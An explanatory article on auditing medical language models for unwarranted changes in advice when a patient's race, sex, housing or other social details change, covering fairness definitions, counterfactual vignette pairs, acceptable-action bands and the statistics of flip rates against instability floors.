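# Auditing how language models respond to patients' social context in medicine

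## Why clinical language models are tested for their response to social context

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of human writing to continue text, which lets it answer questions, summarise records or draft letters. Hospitals, clinicians and patients now use such models for medical work. Social context means any fact or cue in the prompt (the text given to the model) about who a patient is or how they live, such as race, sex, income, housing, insurance, language, or a reputation in the record for coming in too often. To audit a model's response to social context, a tester changes one of these details, keeps the medical facts the same, and measures whether the advice changes. A patient's circumstances can be a good clinical or practical reason for different advice, so testers look for changes that have no such reason.

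Clinicians have treated patients differently by race and sex, and text about medicine contains traces of that treatment. Language models trained on this text may reproduce the differences, so auditors need to test each model to find out whether it does.

Developers are building language models into tools for documentation, triage and decision support, as Young and Matthews note in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). A documentation tool drafts visit notes, and a triage tool suggests how urgent a new arrival's case is from the first few lines about them. Clinicians were already using ChatGPT to write to patients when Zack, Lehman and colleagues wrote *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (2024). Many people also ask a chatbot about their symptoms instead of going to a clinic. *Same child, different risk*, a study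 of how models account for childhood obesity, cites survey evidence from 2024 that lay users found chatbots roughly as trustworthy as search engines for health questions.

Social details reach the model differently in each of these settings. A triage note may state that a patient is homeless, while a chatbot user may reveal much about their social circumstances indirectly, through spelling, dialect or a mention of missed shifts.

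### Why one prompt can give two answers

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software samples text by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. The temperature, *T*, sets how random the choice of token is. Zack and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.7, the default on the service they used.

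Suppose the next token is a triage level, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives level 2 a probability of 60% and level 3 a probability of 40%. Two runs of the same prompt will then give different levels 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), though nothing about the patient has changed. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 69% and 31%. At zero, the software always picks the more likely token.

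A tester can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so that it repeats the same draws. This still does not guarantee identical answers, partly because servers process many requests together, which can introduce tiny rounding differences. Young and Matthews cite work by Atil and colleagues, who found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of models set up to be deterministic.

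If changing a patient's name moves the probability of level 2 from 60% to 55%, an auditor who compares one answer per version will almost certainly miss the effect. If the two answers do differ, the name may not be the reason. The flip rate, the share of paired cases in which the decision changes, therefore means little unless the auditor also reruns the unedited prompt to see how often the decision changes by chance.

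### Triage and the test case

Triage means sorting patients by urgency. Many emergency departments use the five-level Emergency Severity Index (ESI). Level 1 is for patients who need a life-saving intervention immediately. Level 2 is for high-risk situations, new confusion, and severe pain or distress. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many resources the visit will take, such as blood tests, scans, or intravenous drugs. Patients who need two or more are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. Dangerous vital signs can move a level 3 patient to level 2.

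Auditors mostly test models on vignettes, which are short written cases. Here is an invented one:

> A 38-year-old man has had severe pain in his left flank for two hours, spreading to the groin. He is pacing and has vomited once. His temperature is 36.9 °C, his pulse is 96, and his blood pressure is 146/88. He has no allergies.

This looks like a kidney stone. He will probably need blood and urine tests, a scan and intravenous pain relief, so he belongs at level 3 at least. Whether he goes up to level 2 depends largely on how bad the nurse thinks the pain is, since no instrument can measure it.

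Adding the sentence "He has been sleeping in his car" creates a counterfactual pair, two versions that differ only in one social detail. That detail is a reason to rethink a discharge plan that tells the patient to rest at home, but not to make him wait longer. If the suggested level drops to 4, the model has under-triaged him, meaning it has rated him as less urgent than he is.

### The disparities a model could learn

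Pain is a common subject in this literature because its assessment depends so much on the observer's judgment. Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, collected some of the older American figures. In one emergency department, 57% of Black patients with limb fractures received painkillers, compared with 74% of White patients, although the two groups reported similar pain. In another study, physicians underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients. Among people with advanced cancer, 35% of minority patients received the prescriptions that World Health Organization guidelines called for, compared with 50% of other patients.

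*"Morbus Mediterraneus" and its impact on medical care in Germany* reports a similar finding from a 2024 Johns Hopkins conference study, in which Black surgical patients were 74% more likely than White patients to receive opioids alone rather than the combination of drugs that controls pain better. The evidence on sex is less consistent. Young and Matthews describe an emergency-department cohort in which women and men had similar pain scores but 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid, while other studies are harder to reconcile.

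Figures like these do not show whether clinicians recognised the pain and left it untreated, or never recognised it. Hoffman and colleagues investigated the second possibility. They gave 222 White medical students and residents two mock cases, one with a Black patient and one with a White patient, and asked them to rate each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommend a treatment. The trainees also rated statements about biological differences between Black and White people, 11 of which were false. About half marked at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. About 40% of first-year students and 25% of residents accepted the claim that Black people have thicker skin.

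Trainees who held more of these beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's and made less accurate treatment recommendations for the Black patient. Those who held few of them rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher than the White patient's. Because these differences roughly cancelled out, the study links the underrating to the beliefs but does not show that White trainees as a whole underrated Black patients' pain.

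The evidence for that link is weaker than its fame suggests. *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment*, a later working paper by Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), found the association only among White trainees. Hoffman and colleagues had also run an online experiment with 92 White laypeople, which Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated with 503 participants in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry on *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, records that attempt as failed and lists no repeat of the trainee study. These results don't change the evidence for the treatment gaps themselves, which comes from other data, but they leave the claim that doctors undertreat Black patients because they believe in thicker skin as a hypothesis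 with moderate support rather than the established cause.

The cause may not matter much for a language model, which learns to predict the next word. It can learn a link between a patient's race and a weaker prescription from notes in which the two occur together, whatever the prescriber was thinking. It can also learn the false beliefs directly from text that states them.

### A warning from an older kind of software

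Health systems faced a version of this problem before chatbots. American hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one widely used product had given to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' medical records and costs.

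They asked whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. A score *R* is fair in this sense for an outcome *Y* if patients with equal scores have the same average outcome regardless of race, or E[*Y* | *R*, White] = E[*Y* | *R*, Black]. When the outcome was health, the averages differed by race. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Correcting the gap would have raised the Black share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

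The fault came from the developers' decision to use future cost as a stand-in for future need. Because Black patients have less access to care, the health system spends less on them when they are equally ill. The algorithm predicted spending reasonably well, so its scores reflected this unequal access.

Race was not among the algorithm's inputs, so comparing its scores for two identical files, one labelled Black and one White, would have shown no difference. This is a limit of the paired method, which most audits of language models now use.

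### From résumés to prompts

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the cause because they had the inputs, the outputs and data on what happened to the patients afterwards. Outsiders seldom have all three. Economists who study hiring had long faced the same difficulty because they cannot see everything an employer sees, so something other than discrimination could always explain a gap in outcomes between Black and White applicants.

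One early way to test for hiring discrimination was to send pairs of trained actors, one White and one from a minority group, to apply for the same jobs. Researchers matched each pair on height, dress and manner. But no two people match completely, and the actors knew what the study was about. The method also cost so much that studies used few pairs, so a single badly matched pair could sway the result.

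Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, instead answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, assigning the names at random. They chose names that were far more common in one racial group than the other in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They excluded Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black according to the records but not to the people surveyed.

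Applicants with White names got one callback for about every 10 résumés, and applicants with Black names got one for about every 15. A White name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience did. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names to résumés at random, so only the name could explain the gap. It is less certain what employers inferred from the names, which might suggest social class as well as race. The researchers found little relationship between callbacks for each name and the education of mothers who had chosen it.

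The résumé study's design transfers easily to language models, and Young and Matthews trace how researchers adapted it. The studies closest to the original vary the name in requests for advice, hiring decisions and salary recommendations, while clinical audits vary the patient in a vignette. Models suit the design better than employers in one respect. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, but a model starts each fresh session with no trace of the last, so a tester can submit both versions of a case hundreds of times with every other word identical. Medical researchers had also spent years giving clinicians vignettes that differed only in the patient's race or sex, and the first tests of chatbots reused some of those cases directly.

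In mid-2023, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (*Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, 2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each. Every model produced debunked racial claims in some runs, and all of them gave false information about skin thickness, though GPT-4 correctly denied any racial difference in pain threshold all five times. Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging 9% less often for Black patients than for White ones. In a case of sore throat, it ranked the correct diagnosis first for every White patient but for only 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. Yet in one vignette it rated White men as more likely to be exaggerating their pain than Black, Hispanic or Asian patients, the opposite of what the human studies suggest. Yang, Liu and colleagues (*Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, 2024)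 found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 projected higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, 2025) reviewed 24 studies from this period and counted 22 that found bias. That count looks too high, because their own summary lists four studies with minimal or no significant bias. They also warn that null results often go unpublished.

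In an early test, Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to invent patients with 18 different conditions, and 966 of its 1,000 sarcoidosis patients were Black. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two later models that work through intermediate steps before answering. Their mix of patients was no more realistic. Across the conditions, the share of Black patients exceeded the real one by a median of 44 percentage points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 in the published GPT-4 data. These results don't show how the models would advise on actual patients, since a model could make nearly every invented sarcoidosis patient Black and still recommend the same treatment regardless of race.

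## Which changes in advice are justified and which are not

The man with flank pain who sleeps in his car should get a different discharge plan, but he should not have to wait longer for care. Auditors need to judge these changes separately, because counting both as bias would penalise good care and excusing both would miss the harm. Statistics alone cannot determine which changes are justified. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) says this of its own method, which measures how sensitive a model is to a detail but not whether that sensitivity is appropriate.

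The auditor therefore needs to decide what counts as an error, preferably before seeing any results. Researchers have defended three rules: give identical cases identical advice, fit the advice to the patient's circumstances, or make outcomes equal across groups. The same output can be an error under one rule but not under another.

### Identical advice for identical cases

The simplest rule is invariance, which means that the advice should stay the same if only the patient's identity changes. Pain relief is the standard example, since two people with the same fracture and the same pain need the same drug, whatever their race. The rule is also easy to apply, because the auditor compares two outputs without having to decide what the right answer was.

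Auditors often trace this idea to counterfactual fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Let *A* be the protected attribute, such as race, *X* the other facts on file, and *U* the background factors that nobody observes. A prediction *Ŷ* is counterfactually fair if, for every possible value *y* and every other group *a′*,

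$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a)$$

Here *x* and *a* are the person's actual facts and group, and the subscript *a′* means that the person's group is set to *a′* and everything group membership influences changes with it. Calculating this requires a causal model, a set of equations describing how some facts influence others. The analyst infers *U* from the person's actual data, changes the group to *a′*, and recalculates everything the group influences, including the prediction.

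Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will therefore overcharge that group without asking about race. The price would stay the same if only the race on the application form were changed, but changing race in the causal model would also change the colour of the car, and so the price.

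Replacing "White" with "Black" in a vignette changes the patient's recorded race but leaves their address, job, blood pressure and medical history the same. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes its word swaps as a test of invariance to a string of text, not as a causal counterfactual.

Even the effect of the wording is hard to isolate. Yang and colleagues call a word swap a compound treatment, because the new word differs from the old one in frequency and associations as well as in the attribute being tested. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam-style cases, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. A word swap can show that a model responds to a particular word in a particular kind of note if the response exceeds what harmless rewording produces.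 Even then, it doesn't show how belonging to the group that the word names would affect a patient's care.

For medicine, though, the narrower test may be better. Suppose discrimination has raised a patient's blood pressure. In the counterfactual world where the patient belongs to another group, the blood pressure is normal and the patient needs no drug. A prescriber who strictly followed counterfactual fairness would have to disregard the part of the illness that discrimination caused, and so would undertreat the real patient. A clinical audit avoids this problem by holding the medical facts fixed. Kusner and colleagues had in mind decisions such as lending, policing and law-school admission, where disregarding the effects of past disadvantage usually helps the person. They also mention variants that let some of those effects count.

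Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a more basic objection. To ask what would have happened to someone of another race, an analyst must decide what else about that person stays the same, and they argue that this can require an incoherent theory of what race is. Similarity between the real person and the imagined one is also vague, so different choices about what counts as similar can lead to contradictory verdicts. An auditor of language models can partly answer this objection, because the model processes two actual notes and nobody has to imagine another person. But this answer defends only the narrow claim that changing the words in a note changes the model's output.

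The practical objection to invariance is that identity sometimes matters clinically. Kasirzadeh and Smart themselves cite prostate cancer screening as an accepted medical use of such attributes. Defenders of invariance usually respond by limiting the rule to cases where the attribute should make no difference. For instance, one dataset that Yang and colleagues reanalysed leaves out questions about sex-specific conditions such as ovarian cancer. That is sensible, but someone must first decide where sex is relevant, and the invariance rule doesn't help with that decision.

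### Advice that fits the patient's life

On the second view, a doctor who gives everyone the same advice may be making a mistake. *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver, 2010) examines contextual errors, which are unsuitable care plans that result from overlooking a patient's circumstances or behaviour. Actors playing patients made unannounced visits to 111 internal medicine physicians. In one script, described in *Patients' life circumstances an important factor in care* (Moyer, 2010), a patient with asthma mentioned wheezing at night, which hinted at a medical complication, and being out of work, which hinted at trouble paying for medicine.

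Each of the four scripts had several versions, so following up a hint revealed a complication in some visits but not in others. Across 399 visits, physicians produced error-free plans 73% of the time when there was no complication, 38% when there was a medical one, 22% when the complication was in the patient's life, and 9% when there were both kinds. The researchers wrote the scripts to create chances for error, so these figures don't measure error rates in everyday practice. They do show that doctors who handled the textbook version of a case often failed when the right plan depended on the patient's life.

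In *Defining and Exposing Contextual Errors in Medical Decision Making*, Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues had sixteen physicians agree before the visits on what would count as a mistake in each case. Auditors of language models also need to decide this before they begin testing.

Later studies used real patients, who carried audio recorders into their appointments at clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes*, Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2013) looked for clues such as missed appointments or worsening diabetes, then listened for whether the doctor asked about them and adapted the plan. The original problem improved in 68 of 96 cases (71%) when the doctor took account of the circumstance behind the clue, compared with 28 of 61 (46%) when the doctor did not. In *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback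 Quality Improvement Program*, Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) found almost the same gap, 73% against 46%, in 4,496 recorded visits.

Nobody randomised patients to receive an adapted plan, so some of the gap may reflect better doctors or easier problems. The patients were also mostly older men, and for several outcomes any improvement counted as success. Still, the agreement between the two studies is good evidence that considering patients' circumstances is part of proper medicine. Ignoring them can also cost money. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* cites a median excess of $231 per visit when internists missed the clues and ordered unnecessary tests and treatments.

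Taking account of circumstances can lead a doctor or a model to stereotype. For example, when a patient misses two appointments, the doctor might conclude that people like this don't look after themselves. The method in these studies guards against this by treating a clue as a reason to ask. In the 2020 study, clinicians asked about 3,768 clues and uncovered a relevant circumstance 57% of the time. Had they assumed one in every case, they would have been wrong more than 40% of the time. So if a prompt only hints at poverty, the model should usually ask about it.

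Asking does not remove every difficulty. Many medical specialists in the interview study *On paper it was a surgical success* struggled to tell patients' circumstances from their preferences. A patient who declines a weekly clinic visit may dislike clinics or may have no way to get there, and a transport voucher would help only with the second problem.

*Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* uses the term "contextual error" for AI outputs that seem plausible but miss critical information about the patient or the situation. The closest general test of whether language models can tell when differences between groups matter comes from outside medicine. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 32 rewarded models for treating groups alike. They built eight new benchmarks,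 each with 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 where it does not. One question asks which headgear a shop with a no-hats rule might refuse to allow at a job interview, a baseball cap or a hijab. The right answer is the cap, because American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

Wang and colleagues score the answers with two metrics:

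$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C} \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

For questions on which the groups differ, *A* counts the answers that pick the right group, *B* those that pick the wrong one, and *C* those that say there is no difference. For questions on which the model should treat the groups alike, *D* and *E* count the answers that pick one group or the other. DiffAware measures how many of the real differences the model recognises, and CtxtAware measures how often it is right when it draws a distinction. A model that always picked a group, and picked correctly whenever a right choice existed, would score 1 on DiffAware but 0.5 on CtxtAware.

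Two of the ten models, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores. Adding instructions to avoid bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer, after the instructions were added, that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

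The models date from 2024, the questions are multiple choice, and Wang and colleagues say the benchmarks don't cover medical reasons for treating groups differently, so the scores are not estimates of clinical performance. But they do suggest that telling a clinical model to ignore demographics is a risky fix, because it might also suppress advice that a patient needs.

### Equal results across groups

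The third approach judges a model by what happens to groups of patients. Its bluntest form is demographic parity, which requires the model to make a given decision equally often in each group: P(*Ŷ* | *A* = 0) = P(*Ŷ* | *A* = 1). *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) presents this as a natural choice for anyone concerned with equity between groups, but also gives the usual objection that it permits blatantly unfair choices about individuals. For example, a hospital could scan equal shares of Black and White patients but pick the wrong patients in one group. Parity is also a poor target when need differs between groups. Black Americans should receive treatment for sickle cell disease far more often than White Americans because the disease is far more common among them.

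Under the assumptions of Kusner and colleagues, a prediction that uses nothing influenced by group membership is statistically independent of the group, so every group receives the same mix of predictions. This makes a rule about fairness to individuals very close to a rule about group totals. Clinical audits hold the medical facts fixed, which breaks this link.

Equality of opportunity, a version better suited to medicine, compares only patients with the same need. It requires the model to flag, in each group, the same share of patients who need urgent care. A stricter version also requires it to wrongly flag the same share of those who don't. Calibration requires predicted risks to match actual rates in every group, so 30% of patients given a 30% risk should turn out to be ill. Obermeyer and colleagues tested a closely related property, whether patients with the same score were equally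 healthy across groups.

The two demands usually conflict, though both sound reasonable. In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 patients each, of whom 200 in the first and 100 in the second need urgent care. In each group, a triage tool correctly flags 80% of the patients who need urgent care and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Need urgent care | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
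|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Second group | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is less likely to be correct in the second group. To make flags equally reliable in both groups while still catching 80 patients in the second, the tool would have to cut false alarms there from 90 to 40. The second group's false-alarm rate would then be 4.4%, compared with 10% in the first.

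The same thing happens with risk scores. Let *p* be the share of a group that needs care, *x* the average score of those who need it, and *y* the average score of those who don't. If the scores are calibrated, their average across the whole group must equal *p*:

$$p = px + (1-p)y \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{y}{1-x} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Equal treatment of equal need would make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. The left side would then be the same too, so *p* would also have to be the same unless prediction were perfect (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0). Kusner and colleagues report the corresponding result for yes-or-no predictions and respond that decisions shouldn't be based on an outcome that group membership affects. This recommendation suits loans better than medicine, where the outcome is often the illness that needs treating.

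An auditor therefore has to choose, and should do so based on how the tool will be used. In triage, a missed emergency is usually the worst error, which favours equal detection rates. If nurses will read the output as a probability, it should be calibrated.

Equal-results tests can also mislead because the recorded outcomes may be biased. Kusner and colleagues give the example of arrest data, which partly reflect where the police patrol. Similarly, if nurses at a hospital have underrated Black patients' pain, a model that reproduces their triage levels equally well for everyone will have equal error rates but will still underrate Black patients' pain. The best defence is to choose an outcome that measures health more directly, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared chronic conditions as well as costs.

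### Four cases

Unopened insulin needs refrigeration, while a vial in use generally keeps for about four weeks at room temperature. A patient with no refrigerator may need smaller, more frequent supplies or a clinic that will store the rest. A model that gives this patient the standard three-month prescription passes an invariance test but makes a contextual error. Withholding insulin, or assuming that the patient won't take it, would be unwarranted. Weiner and colleagues describe a similar case in the 2020 study. A diabetic patient's medicines had twice been stolen from an apartment entryway, so the clinician had them sent to the clinic's pharmacy instead. Four months later the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, had fallen from 9.1 to 7.4.

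If the patient with flank pain is changed from a man to a 38-year-old woman, a pregnancy test before a CT scan becomes good practice, because the scan would expose a fetus to radiation. If the same edit also leads the model to recommend weaker pain relief, that change is unwarranted, so the auditor has to judge each decision separately. Even for the test, sex is only a stand-in for the possibility of pregnancy, since a woman who has had a hysterectomy doesn't need one and a transgender man might.

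**Race in kidney-function equations.** Laboratories use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Suppose two patients, one of them Black, have identical blood results and would both get 18 without the multiplier. The Black patient's result becomes 20.9. In the United States, patients can start accruing waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so only the other patient would qualify.

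Defenders of the multiplier pointed out that it improved the average fit to measured kidney function in the research data. Critics replied that race is a crude social label, with no clear answer for a patient of mixed ancestry, and that the adjustment could delay care. In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended a new equation without it. That equation tends to underestimate kidney function slightly in Black patients and overestimate it slightly in others, so treating patients identically made accuracy somewhat less equal between the groups. The task force also urged wider use of cystatin C, a blood marker that gives good estimates without a race term. An auditor's list of justified differences therefore needs a date, because a model that applies the multiplier now is making an error, even though doing so was standard practice in 2019.

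Suppose the note says that the man with flank pain has a husband, and the model adds a referral to psychiatry. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a large experiment in which sociodemographic labels shifted models' mental-health referrals. Depression is more common, on average, among gay men, but that supports, at most, asking a few screening questions, which American guidelines already recommend for adults in general. This patient has no psychiatric symptoms, and the referral would take up his time and leave a misleading entry in his record. The referral is unjustified under both invariance and contextual care. It might still pass equal-results tests, because a calibrated risk score could legitimately be higher for a group with a higher average risk.

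In the insulin case, the detail in the prompt is the reason for different advice. In the other three, the label is a proxy for a possible pregnancy, actual kidney function, or the patient's mood, each of which a clinician could check directly. A working test for hard cases is whether the label would still change the advice if the model had that direct information. If it would, the change is probably unwarranted.

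### Turning the distinction into a test

Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote down in advance which differences in advice they would accept, because a clever reader can find a medical excuse for almost any difference after seeing it. Each entry in their list pairs a patient attribute with a task and gives the direction in which a difference is clinically defensible. They report a difference in that direction as a description of the model's behaviour, and count a difference in the other direction as evidence of bias.

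| Attribute | Decision | Difference accepted in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Limited English proficiency | Time until follow-up | Shorter |
| Limited English proficiency | Referral | More often |
| Insurance | Pain relief or triage level | None |
| Age | Any | None |
| Any | Stigmatising language in the notes | None |

The direction of a change matters because exempting changes in both directions would hide harm. A patient who speaks little English may benefit from an earlier check that the treatment plan was clear, but no similar reason justifies a later one. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not exempt differences in pain relief by insurance, because they want to catch those differences. They leave age off the list of exemptions because emergency departments under-triage older people, while hospitals also over-treat people at the end of life. As a result, the audit will flag a possible disparity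 even when a model reasonably rates chest pain as more urgent at 80 than at 30. The list is also based on the researchers' own judgment, and clinicians have not yet approved it.

A list of this kind covers differences between two answers, but both answers could be wrong. Auditors can check for this with the acceptable-action band, which is the set of decisions that clinicians would defend for a given case. For the man with flank pain, the band might contain ESI levels 2 and 3. If the model puts him at level 2 when he has a home and level 3 when he sleeps in his car, both answers are defensible, but the difference is still concerning. If it puts him at level 4 when he sleeps in his car, that answer is outside the band, so the model has also made a clinical error.

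Bellibatlu and colleagues propose a flip rate restricted to the band. This rate is the share of pairs with differing decisions, counting only pairs in which both decisions are acceptable. The auditor must still compare the rate with the instability floor, the rate at which decisions change by chance.

Counting only pairs with both decisions inside the band can hide the worst disparities. Suppose that 80 of 100 pairs have both decisions inside the band and 8 of those differ, for a rate of 10%. In the other 20, the housed patient gets an acceptable level and the homeless patient gets a dangerous one. Those 20 are the worst results in the audit, but the 10% rate excludes them. A developer could even lower the rate by making a model worse, if borderline cases moved out of the band and were no longer counted. An auditor should always report the out-of-band decisions for each group alongside the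 restricted rate.

A band can also be wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw theirs from published guidelines, which come from the same health system whose disparities prompted the audit. If accepted practice undertreats pain, a model that undertreats everyone equally may stay inside the band. An audit's results also depend on who judges the answers. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, asked physicians and specialists in health equity to rate a model's answers to one mixed set of medical questions. The physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings and the equity specialists in 22.0%.

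The method can allow for warranted differences if the auditor writes a separate band of acceptable advice for each version of a case. A three-month supply of insulin is acceptable for a patient who has a refrigerator but not for one who doesn't, so a model that recommends it in both versions fails the second. When the edit should make no difference, such as changing the patient's race in a case about pain relief, the two bands are identical. A single audit could then catch both unwarranted changes and missing ones, though clinicians would have more work.

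Clinicians have barely begun to review the bands of Bellibatlu and colleagues. One geriatrician has reviewed four drafts, two of them outside her specialty, and has not yet returned her signed statement. Their software does not calculate the restricted flip rate until clinicians have approved the bands.

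## How to measure a change in advice

After deciding which changes in advice would be wrong, an auditor tests whether the model makes them. Sampled answers vary by chance, so the auditor has to separate that variation from the effect of the social detail. Most of the mathematics is simplest for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient gets an urgent triage level (ESI 1 or 2).

### The flip rate and the instability floor

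If an auditor runs 200 cases once with the patient housed and once with the patient sleeping in a car, and the model's decision differs in 30 of them, the flip rate is 15%.

The instability floor is the same measure for two runs of an identical prompt. Suppose the model answers yes with probability *p* on each run. The chance of a yes followed by a no is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance of a no followed by a yes is the same, so the floor is

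$$f = 2p(1-p)$$

If a model chooses between two answers and gives one of them with probability *p*, two independent runs of the same prompt will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This probability is zero if the model always gives the same answer, 18% when *p* is 0.9, and reaches its maximum of 50% when *p* is one half.

An auditor who sees only the answers has to estimate the floor by repeating the prompt. If *k* of *R* runs give a yes, then *k*(*R* − *k*) of the *R*(*R* − 1)/2 pairs of runs disagree. For example, if three of ten runs give a yes, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 47%. The auditor then averages these estimates over many cases.

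Some studies instead count how often the answer changed at least once, but that figure grows with the number of runs. At *p* = 0.9, the answer will vary in 41% of sets of five runs and 65% of sets of ten, while the floor stays at 18%. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for clinical agents, models that can take actions such as ordering a test, using five runs of each task. One small model, Qwen3-4B, varied its orders at least once in half of the tasks where it ordered anything, but its orders differed in only 29% of pairs of runs. The pairwise figure is the one to compare with studies that used a different number of runs.

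### What a real effect adds to the flip rate

Let $p_0$ be the probability of a yes for the original case and $p_1$ the probability for the edited one. With one independent run of each, the expected flip rate is

$$d = p_0(1-p_1) + p_1(1-p_0) = p_0 + p_1 - 2p_0p_1$$

The mean of the two floors is

$$\bar{f} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p_0(1-p_0) + 2p_1(1-p_1)\right] = p_0 + p_1 - p_0^2 - p_1^2$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves

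$$d - \bar{f} = p_0^2 - 2p_0p_1 + p_1^2 = (p_1 - p_0)^2 = \delta^2$$

The expected flip rate is therefore the mean of the two floors plus δ², where δ is the difference in probability between the versions. Bellibatlu and colleagues presented this result in *Instability Floors* in September 2026, and it changes how to interpret most published flip rates.

Suppose a model gives an urgent level with probability 0.40 when the patient has a home and 0.30 when he sleeps in his car. In a triage tool, one in ten homeless patients would lose an urgent place in the queue because of that difference. The floor, which is how often two independent runs of the same prompt disagree, is 48% for the first prompt and 42% for the second, with a mean of 45%. The expected flip rate between the two prompts is 46%, only one percentage point above that mean.

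Over 1,000 cases, chance alone typically moves the flip rate by about 1.6 points, more than the effect does. Even an auditor who knew the floor exactly would need about 19,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the excess above it. A flip rate close to the floor is therefore no evidence that the model is fair.

The problem is worse when the auditor measures the floor on only one version. If the auditor reruns only the housed version, the floor is 48%, so the flip rate of 46% falls below it even though the effect is real. Young and Matthews write that nobody can attribute a flip rate below the floor to the demographic change. That is true of the flip rate alone, but the demographic change may still be affecting the advice.

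The derivation also assumes that the two runs are independent, which they may not be if they share a seed. In the ideal case, both versions of the example use the same random number between 0 and 1, and the model answers yes if the number is below 0.40 for the first version or below 0.30 for the second. The answers then differ only when the number is between 0.30 and 0.40, which happens 10% of the time and always in the same direction. Sharing seeds therefore makes an effect easier to see, but comparing that 10% with a floor of 45% from unshared seeds would make the model look far steadier than it is.

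Young and Matthews asked Ministral-3, a small model, to rate pain in 50 published cases. Its rating changed in 50.5% of reruns of the same prompt with a new seed. When they changed the patient's stated race or sex, the rating changed in 10.1% of pairs with a shared seed and 50.4% of pairs with different seeds. Only the 50.4% figure should be compared with the 50.5% rerun rate, because both come from runs with different seeds. Sharing seeds made almost no difference for the models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a rating.

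### Counting which way the decisions flip

An auditor can easily find the effect in the triage example by recording the direction of each flip. Over 1,000 independent cases, with one run of each version, only the housed patient will get the urgent level in about 280 pairs (0.40 × 0.70), and only the homeless patient will in about 180 (0.30 × 0.60). If housing made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the split would be close to 230 each.

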